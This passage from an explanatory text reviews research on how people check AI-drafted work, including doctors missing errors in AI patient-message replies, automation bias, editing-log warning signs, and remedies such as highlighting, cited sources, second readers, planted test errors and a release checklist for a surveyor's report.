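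The worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. If handing over a little of the work makes the worker better off, handing over all of it is better still, so a tiny difference in ability can move the worker from doing the whole task by hand to delegating all of it.

In Huang and colleagues' model, an employer can get worse work from a worker who is better at catching errors, even when each worker chooses sensibly for themselves. In the paper's illustrative settings, a worker gets the task right 75% of the time by hand, and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. Take two workers who are equally efficient by hand (0.78 on the model's scale) and almost equally good at catching errors (0.31 and 0.32). The weaker checker works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. The stronger checker finds it just worthwhile to delegate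 and check, which takes about a quarter less effort but succeeds only 73% of the time.

A better AI can also make the results worse. When the AI is right 65% of the time, a worker with a hand efficiency of 0.75 who is very poor at catching errors does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 67%, the worker is better off delegating without a check, and the success rate falls to 67%. This can't happen in Lijo's model, where the reviewer counts the full loss from every error and always starts from a machine draft. An employer who buys a better tool should therefore find out whether staff have stopped doing tasks by hand that they still do better than the AI.

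The sudden switches depend partly on how Huang and colleagues set up the problem. When they add a penalty to the model that grows faster as workers delegate more, some workers delegate only part of the task and the change becomes smoother. The numbers above are illustrative, and no experiment has tested whether real workers switch suddenly. To show how an employer might estimate the model's quantities, Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician fully matched the experts' diagnoses in 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 15 of 38 and took about a third less time. This fits the pattern, but a difference of two cases is far too small to establish it.

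The conflict of interest doesn't depend on those details, and employers can reduce it. In the model, workers can end up delegating more and checking less when their time is limited or when they overestimate the AI. Paying workers for checks that the employer can observe leads more of them to check. Training people to catch errors is often a cheaper way to bring their work up to standard than training them to do the task faster by hand.

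Rewarding visible checks could also encourage people to check only for show, such as by ticking a box beside each paragraph. The surveyor's firm could instead set aside twenty minutes to verify each report and ask the surveyor to save a copy of every record they open. A colleague could then tell from the saved record of the 2014 approval that the surveyor had looked at it and whether the address was right.

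## What people miss when they check a machine draft

A saved copy of the council's record shows that the surveyor opened it, but the surveyor could still have missed the address at the top. In the model Lijo uses, a reviewer who looks long enough will find any error. Real reviewers sometimes read a serious error in a machine draft, change a few words around it and approve the draft.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

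In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care doctors from one hospital system around Baltimore and Washington would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors worked at 13 sites, according to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each doctor received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before "sending" it.

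Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four AI-drafted replies to patients that contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days if untreated.

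Of the 20 doctors, 13 to 15 missed each of the four faulty replies. The reply about the child was among the most often missed, and only five doctors caught the problem. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and one doctor caught all four.

The miss rates were oddly similar for such different errors. A doctor could find the misspelled medicine by proofreading, but would need current guidance to correct the vaccination advice. To catch the other two errors, a doctor had to work out what the symptoms might mean before accepting the draft's answer. If the doctors had only been proofreading, they should have caught the spelling mistake much more often than the rest.

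For each faulty reply, seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits, and at least four others must have edited it but left the error in.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Only one doctor had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a faulty one.

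The study had only 20 doctors, so if 13 of them missed an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, although a real inbox brings more messages and interruptions. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

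### Drafts in real inboxes

Clinicians in real practice often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the system logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals started from the AI's draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the tool's instructions.

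If these clinicians threw away the worst drafts, fewer errors would reach patients than the simulation suggests. But the logs don't record whether the replies they sent were correct. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* says the clinicians preferred shorter, more readable and more informative drafts. A short, readable draft can still be wrong, as the stomach virus reply was.

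The drafts saved little time. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, and clinicians often lost those 24 seconds to reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts. The tool also wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use, inconsistent time savings and a near-universal need for edits in other live trials.

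A Dartmouth study from 2026 is often relevant to this question but easy to misread. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations and reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would spend writing a reply. In the paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), about 144,000 of those conversations served as training data. The researchers tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages, and no clinician edited any of them. Instead, a language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written, and estimated how much the clinician would have to change:

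score = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and R is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model that Seegmiller and colleagues tested, averaged 0.20 for P and 0.43 for R. A clinician would therefore delete four fifths of a typical draft and still have to write more than half of the reply. The model's average score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

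A reply by another clinician scored only 0.24, so much of the gap must come from differences between clinicians, who word things differently and disagree about what to tell patients. Nobody measured editing time either. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of them, and that a doctor who has to edit 75% may do better to start again.

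The study's more useful finding is that the drafts rarely asked about symptoms. Clinicians did so in 36% of their replies, but three small models without special instructions did so in only 2% of theirs. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians offered one in 34% of replies. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, whereas the doctor asked if she could be pregnant. A tired doctor checking that draft could find nothing false in it and send it without asking about pregnancy.

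### When correcting takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a machine less when each correction takes more work. They had 2,784 American crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

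Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). The extra step seems to have discouraged doubtful corrections as well as good ones.

That accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally, but for a surveyor, accepting a wrong roof date is far worse than looking up a correct one. If a firm makes staff fill in a form for every correction, they will probably make fewer needless corrections but miss more errors, which is a bad trade when the stakes are high.

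About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were more favourable missed more errors and were less accurate overall. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but caught enough extra errors to make up for it. The pattern held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but the comparison was not randomised, and people who like AI may differ in other ways. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference.

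How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The last type is like a damp reading that a surveyor takes with the meter set for timber instead of plaster, and that the tool then copies correctly from the notebook. The numbers in the notebook and the draft match, so the reviewer can only catch the error by knowing what the number means.

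Crowd workers were far better at catching small errors than the doctors were at catching the misspelled medicine. The two tasks are hardly comparable, but part of the gap may be because the crowd workers were asked directly whether a single figure was correct, while the doctors had to decide for themselves which parts of each message to doubt.

### Lighter editing that does no harm

People sometimes make fewer changes to a machine draft because it needs fewer. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to prepare for an imaginary conference. Some received the papers' published, human-written abstracts, and others received versions by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half were told which kind they had. Three reviewers then judged each edited abstract, and participants could earn $15 if at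 least two accepted it.

When participants didn't know the source, they changed on average about 63 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts than in the human ones. People with bachelor's or master's degrees edited the AI's text less than the human text, but those with doctorates edited it more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text, while others mistake its fluency for quality.

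Participants edited less when they found an abstract more readable, whether a person or an AI had written it. Their trust in AI made little difference to how much they edited, which is unsurprising for those who didn't know an AI was involved. Among those who did know, people willing to use AI for such work edited the AI's abstracts less.

When participants didn't know the source, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones. Chance could easily explain this difference, so the lighter editing did no visible harm. When participants knew that an abstract came from an AI, reviewers accepted 77%, but this increase was not statistically significant either.

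The reviewers were judging whether each abstract represented the research well, and nobody had planted false claims in the text. The experiment is good evidence that people can sensibly leave fluent prose unedited, but weak evidence that they can safely accept the facts in it. The reviewers might well have accepted an abstract with a wrong percentage. To tell whether light editing is careless, a firm has to look at the errors left in the finished work as well as the number of changes.

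### Why errors get past a careful reader

Automation bias probably explains some of the doctors' misses. Medical Economics also lists confirmation bias, fatigue from overwork, and a failure to think of another diagnosis once the draft contains a plausible one. A doctor who first reads about a stomach virus has to make an effort to look for another explanation. The simulation can't separate these causes or show how many doctors would have thought of a stomach virus without the draft.

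Fluent wording makes checking seem less necessary. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of tools that turn consultations into notes, warns that a note that reads like a clinician's own may discourage scrutiny. Such a tool can attribute words to the wrong speaker. A doctor's question, "Any chest pain?", could become "reports chest pain", as if the patient had said it, and that line would look normal in a medical note. The finding that people edit abstracts less when they are more readable supports this explanation, though it concerns style and not missed errors.

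*For the record*, a review of similar tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes omissions as particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A surveyor can question a sentence about a roof approval, but if the report never mentions the cracked gutter, nothing in the text prompts the surveyor to check for it.

AI reviewers are also worse at noticing missing facts than wrong ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of AI reviewer on transcripts of consultations and pairs of notes that differed by one fact. When the faulty note had an added or altered fact, the reviewers ranked it below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was missing a fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%. The best of the eight designs did not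 flag a note that left out a patient's allergy to an antibiotic. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The seven errors that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions.

The evidence about people is weaker than the explanation suggests. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in the simulation caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each, though four faulty replies are too few to settle much. Omissions are still a serious problem because AI tools make so many of them. In the audits of AI-written medical notes that *One note in three* (2026) collects, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, so they would be most of what reviewers missed even if reviewers caught every type equally often.

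People also pay less attention when there is rarely anything to find. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Automating a process leaves the operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Suppose a surveyor signs ten reports a week, one report in a hundred contains a serious error, and the surveyor catches a third of those errors. The surveyor would then find one about every thirty weeks. The missed errors may not come to light for years, so the clean checks will feel like proof that the tool is reliable.

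Biro and colleagues suggest that this loss of vigilance affected their doctors, since most of the drafts were sound. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so errors weren't rare, and the researchers didn't compare different error rates. Beck and colleagues made their first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no effect on how people treated the next seven. That counts against a quick loss of vigilance, though ten screens may be too few to show a slow one. Anthropic's Claude Code test is better evidence of a loss of vigilance, because people blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, though tiredness could also have caused the decline.

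### Evidence that review works

Some reviewers do much better than the doctors in the simulation. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to catch because speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that look out of place, and a clinician who has just dictated a note knows what it should say.

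Clinicians also pay attention to the facts in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 real consultations. Edits most often concerned orders such as lab tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and much less often language style (7.2%). In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians reported putting more effort into corrections when their work needed more complex reasoning and faced closer billing and legal scrutiny. Neither study counted the errors that clinicians missed.

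People who had been in the room had a great advantage over the doctors in the simulation because they could compare the note with their own memory of the patient. The surveyor can check the damp readings in the same way because they were taken that morning, but has no memory of the roof's history to compare with the draft. Knowledge of the particular case probably matters more than experience of the work, since all 20 doctors in the simulation were practising clinicians and still missed most of the errors.

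Human drafts contain errors too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was very strict, and a sensibly brief note could fail for leaving something out. The lead author also works for a company that sells AI evaluation. Still, a physician on the team looked at eight of the repaired notes and agreed that each had contained a real defect.

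AI drafts are not necessarily better than human ones. In a comparison cited in *One note in three*, 30 raters who didn't know who had written each note scored those from eleven AI products below human ones on every measure of quality. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) found that 16 primary care doctors considered AI drafts comparable with colleagues' replies. Whether a firm's finished work gets worse with AI therefore depends on how many errors its staff made before, as well as how many they now miss. The simulation shows that a doctor's approval is a weak guarantee, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer without the drafts.

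### Signs in an editing log

Many drafting tools record what a reviewer changed and when. A manager can look in these records for signs that checking has become a formality, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| What the log shows | Why it is a worry | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve more drafts unedited, but clients report as many errors as before | Staff may have stopped looking | The complaints concern older work |
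| Nearly all changes are to wording | Names, dates and figures may be going unchecked | The reviewer checked them and they were right |
| Reviewers cut and reword but never add anything | They may not be asking what is missing | The tool tends to write too much |
| Nobody opens a source | The reviewer may only be proofreading | The reviewer used a paper notebook |
| Approval comes faster than anyone could read the draft | Nobody read all of it | The reviewer read a printed copy |
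| Corrections fall away late in a long session | The reviewer may be tired | The later drafts were simpler |
| Corrections drop after the firm starts asking for a reason | Staff may be avoiding the extra work | They are making fewer needless changes |

These signs follow from the studies above and from the difference between proofreading and verification, but nobody has tested how well they predict missed errors. Reading time is especially easy to misuse. Approval of a fourteen-page report after twenty seconds is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't check it properly, but a longer time is only weak evidence that they did. In the experiment with emissions tables, participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they misjudged.

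The number of edits can also mislead, since several doctors edited each faulty reply without removing the error. A record of what the reviewer changed and which sources they opened is more informative. If the surveyor's log shows fourteen changes to wording, none to a date or figure, and no visit to the council's website, the manager should ask how the surveyor checked the roof approval. A record of which cases people had opened could have shown whether anyone at Sullivan & Cromwell did the line-by-line check before the firm's second review failed.

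## What helps a check catch more errors

Managers have many remedies to choose from when reviewers only change wording, but several have worked less well in experiments than one might expect. Reviewers' opinions are also an unreliable guide to what works. In one experiment, translators edited more of the serious errors when they had a tool that most of them considered useless.

### Marking doubtful passages

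A drafting tool could highlight the words most likely to be wrong, so that the surveyor would see "2014" in yellow and look it up first. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested such highlights on professionals correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Of the 42 translators in the study, 24 did the main editing task, in four groups of six.

One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights wherever at least two of three earlier translators had changed the text. The remaining groups saw automatic highlights, based either on a program trained on human error markings or on the translation model's uncertainty about each word.

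The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. The groups with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of these errors than the group without highlights. But most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called them distracting or too inaccurate to rely on.

With only six people in each group, some of the gain could be luck. But the translators' low opinion of the highlights is weak evidence against using them, because people can't easily tell which errors they would have missed without help. A firm that tries highlighting should count the errors staff catch with and without it, as well as asking whether they like it.

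The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors, while the other two kinds missed some. This looks promising, but it may not hold for errors the model makes itself. The researchers inserted these errors by hand, and a model may well be uncertain about words it did not generate. It could be much more confident about a false date that it generated.

### Explaining how the tool works

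People who understand why a language model invents things should be more suspicious of what it writes. *From Use to Oversight* tested a version of this idea on 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter, and two of every five of the assistant's suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

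People who had learned how the tool worked left more mistakes in their letters than the other group and accepted more faulty suggestions per word written. They also found the tool easier to use. *From Use to Oversight* suggests that understanding the system may have made them trust it too much. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, and their letters were of similar quality apart from the mistakes.

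This result should not discourage firms from offering training. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, which shows how much results from small samples can vary. In the main experiment, 67% of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others. Language did not seem to explain the result, but 48 people are too few to rule that out. The mistakes were also ones that proofreading can catch, so the experiment can't show whether such training helps people catch a false date.

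The longer video explained how the assistant generates text but didn't show people where it goes wrong. A surveyor would probably learn more from ten past drafts with the errors circled. Even good training may not be enough, as Sullivan & Cromwell found with its compulsory modules.

### Attaching sources to claims

A link beside each claim speeds up verification only if the linked page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports with citations. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, but the share of claims that passed a check against the cited page ranged from 24% to 77%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, scored highest.

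The form of the source also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched to the answer, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

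| What the reviewer could see | Time per answer | Share of all answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 19% |
| AI-written explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 60% |

The last column is estimated from each group's average acceptance and accuracy. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who accept almost everything correctly accept almost all the true answers. A firm that measured only overall accuracy would therefore miss the danger of the explanations.

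The matching paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with the AI's explanation and slightly more accurate than those with the paragraphs, though the second difference could be chance.

Sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with citations. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

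In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The misleading sources may have come with harder questions, so this difference doesn't prove that the sources changed the doctors' minds. Still, it is a good reason to read a source for details that would rule it out. For example, a surveyor who opens a real roof approval should check the address before the date.

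### Deciding before seeing the draft

All the doctors in that experiment committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Deciding first is meant to help people notice when the machine's answer differs from theirs, instead of adopting it by default. But Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from their experiment whether deciding first helped.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 doctors to compare consulting an AI after making a diagnosis with having it available from the start. The first group diagnosed written cases alone, then saw the AI's assessment and a comparison of it with their own. They scored 75% before seeing the AI's assessment and 82% afterwards. The second group, who could use the AI from the start, scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically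 significant, but the second group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so seeing its answer early mostly meant getting good advice early. The trial included no planted errors in the AI's answers, so it can't show whether deciding first protects people from a bad draft.

Deciding before seeing the machine's recommendation doesn't remove its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates alone and then made them again with an AI's recommendation. On average, their final estimate was about 0.55 points higher for each point their own first estimate was higher, and about 0.44 points higher for each point the AI's was higher.

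This evidence weakens the case for having the surveyor write down a cause for the damp before asking the AI, but I would still recommend it. It takes a minute or two and leaves a record of whether the surveyor changed their mind and why. But where the AI is clearly better than the surveyor, the firm may get better results by showing the AI's answer first.

A milder remedy is to make reviewers answer a question before they can approve a draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts that followed from them. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault. Some reviewers had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a crucial step failed or changed, some did both, and some just clicked "Proceed".

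People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most faulty drafts. A firm has little reason to add either kind of question to every approval.

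### A second human reader

A colleague may notice errors the first reader missed. Based on the simulation with 20 doctors, a randomly chosen doctor would catch a given error roughly 25% to 35% of the time, while at least one of two would catch it roughly 45% to 59% of the time if each read the draft without knowing what the other had decided.

Readers in an office seldom work that independently. Each may leave the checking to the other, as the lawyers in the Kansas case did.

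Giving the second reader a specific job is therefore better than asking for another general look. For example, a colleague could use the surveyor's notes and photographs, without seeing the draft, to list the five findings a buyer most needs to know. If the list includes the cracked gutter but the report doesn't, the surveyor has found an omission that another reading of the draft might well have missed.

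### An AI system as second reader

An AI reader is cheap and doesn't get tired, but its value depends on what the firm asks it to do. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants thought a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had asked a small model to justify the answers. Its explanations sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong, but people who relied on them still accepted most of the wrong answers. A firm should ask its AI reader to look for faults and quote the passage that reveals each one.

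Another approach is to ask the AI for arguments on both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to accuracy overall, but improved it on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The surveyor could use the same method when checking the cause of the damp.

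In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research GPT-4's answers online, which made them more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. People who expect a machine to be right may look for sources that agree with it. The surveyor should therefore search for the roof's history rather than for proof that someone replaced it in 2014.

Questioning the tool that wrote the draft seems to help less. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong. When they could ask follow-up questions, they changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, though all three changes were corrections. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, asked about individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

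Comparing several models is more useful for finding invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when the paper counted only citations that at least three models gave. A reviewer could therefore start by opening the references that only one model gives. But more than 4% of the shared citations were wrong, and a real reference may not support the claim beside it, as in the Kansas briefs.

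An AI reader should also work without seeing the reviewer's conclusion. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but saw signs that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A surveyor who wants a second opinion should leave their own diagnosis out of the prompt. For finding omissions, a human reader is still safer, because AI reviewers did poorly in the tests by Fox and colleagues.

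### Planting errors to measure attention

A firm can plant errors in its own drafts, as many of these researchers did in theirs. Someone other than the reviewer adds a few errors to ordinary drafts, lists them, and removes any the reviewer misses before the drafts go out.

The results also allow an estimate of how many real errors got through:

real errors missed ≈ real errors found × (planted errors missed ÷ planted errors found)

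Suppose a firm plants 20 errors over several months, and its surveyors find 12 of them along with six real ones. They missed eight of the planted errors, so the firm can estimate that they missed four real ones (6 × 8 ÷ 12). With so few planted errors, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about one to 11. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, so a firm should copy mistakes from past reports and include omissions as well as wrong dates.

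The experiments used planted errors to measure attention, so they don't show whether planting them routinely improves it. Staff would plausibly check more carefully if they knew an error might be there, at least for a while. They might also resent what looks like a trap. The firm should tell them in advance and use the results to fix templates and deadlines, not to rank people.

### Release work in Kenya and Nigeria

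Small businesses often have nobody whose main job is checking, so the person who used the AI may also deal with the client. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They use "release work" to mean making a draft defensible before it goes to someone outside the business. Interviewees rarely found producing the draft to be the hard part.

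Some checks were simple. A sales and marketing lead clicked the links in an AI answer, found the pages missing and then searched for real references to support the claims. A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three tools and compared the results. Other people used AI for wording but looked up their facts and statistics elsewhere.

A Kenyan law firm had the most organised check. Its librarian checked the official Gazette and checked with the government printers to see whether Parliament had changed a law. Staff could start from an AI answer but had to consult the legislation and government reports. Unlike most second readers, the librarian had one clear question to answer and an authoritative place to look.

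People also withheld some tasks and data from AI. The research lead at a printing and design business would let AI analyse financial data but never make a financial decision on its own. A partner at the law firm would not rely on ChatGPT for current law, and the sales lead would not give it confidential data such as monthly sales figures.

A trainer in the power sector advised against using AI outside one's own field, because people can't review what they don't understand. A partner in a contracting business, however, had used AI to help write a joint proposal on an unfamiliar subject, and believed the result went far beyond what many experienced people had contributed. That may be true, but the partner knew too little about the subject to judge it well.

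The interviews took place between July and October 2023, when the tools were much weaker. Abdulhamid and colleagues also relied on people's accounts of their own work and did not count the errors that reached clients. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which checks a small business finds practical than of how well those checks work.

### A release procedure

The surveyor's firm could put the more promising remedies into a fixed order:

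1. List the claims that could do harm. Mark every statement that the client might act on and later regret.
2. Verify those claims against their sources. Open the source itself, and correct or cut anything it doesn't support.
3. Read for omissions. Put the draft aside, go through the notes and photographs, and ask whether each important finding is in the draft.
4. Proofread the whole text.
5. Record who checked each important claim, what they compared it with and what nobody checked.
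6. Sign the work, or hold it back if an important claim is still in doubt.

Proofreading comes after the other checks because corrections can introduce new slips. Any sentence the surveyor adds at the third step also needs verifying.

Software may help with the third step when there are many sources. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lays out source documents on a map beside an AI-written summary. One version groups the documents by topic, so a reader can see when the summary ignores a whole group. People checked summaries more accurately and with less effort using the maps than a plain list of sources.

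Here is an invented passage from a draft survey report, with three errors:

> The rear wall is damp up to 0.8 metres above the floor. The council approved a new roof covering in 2014, so the roof should last for many years. The front door sticks in its frame. A joiner could plane the back door in under an hour.

| Step | What the surveyor does | Error caught |
|---|---|---|
| List the harmful claims | Marks the damp reading, the roof approval and the roof's expected life | None yet |
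| Verify | Finds the damp reading in the notebook, then opens the council's record and sees next door's address | The roof approval belongs to another house |
| Read for omissions | Goes through the photographs and finds a cracked gutter above the damp wall | The draft leaves out the gutter |
| Proofread | Notices that the front door has become the back door | The two sentences about the door disagree |
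| Record | Notes the source of each checked claim | None |
| Sign | Confirms that the corrections are in the final version | None |

The corrected passage might read:

> The rear wall is damp up to 0.8 metres above the floor, and the gutter above it is cracked. I found no record of a new roof covering. The felt is torn at the ridge and looks original. The front door sticks in its frame. A joiner could plane it in under an hour.

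The surveyor's record can be just as short: "Damp and roof felt: notebook. Gutter: photograph 31. Roof approval: council record is for next door, so removed. Joiner's time: not checked." The surveyor can sign without checking the joiner's time because a mistake there would cost the buyer very little.
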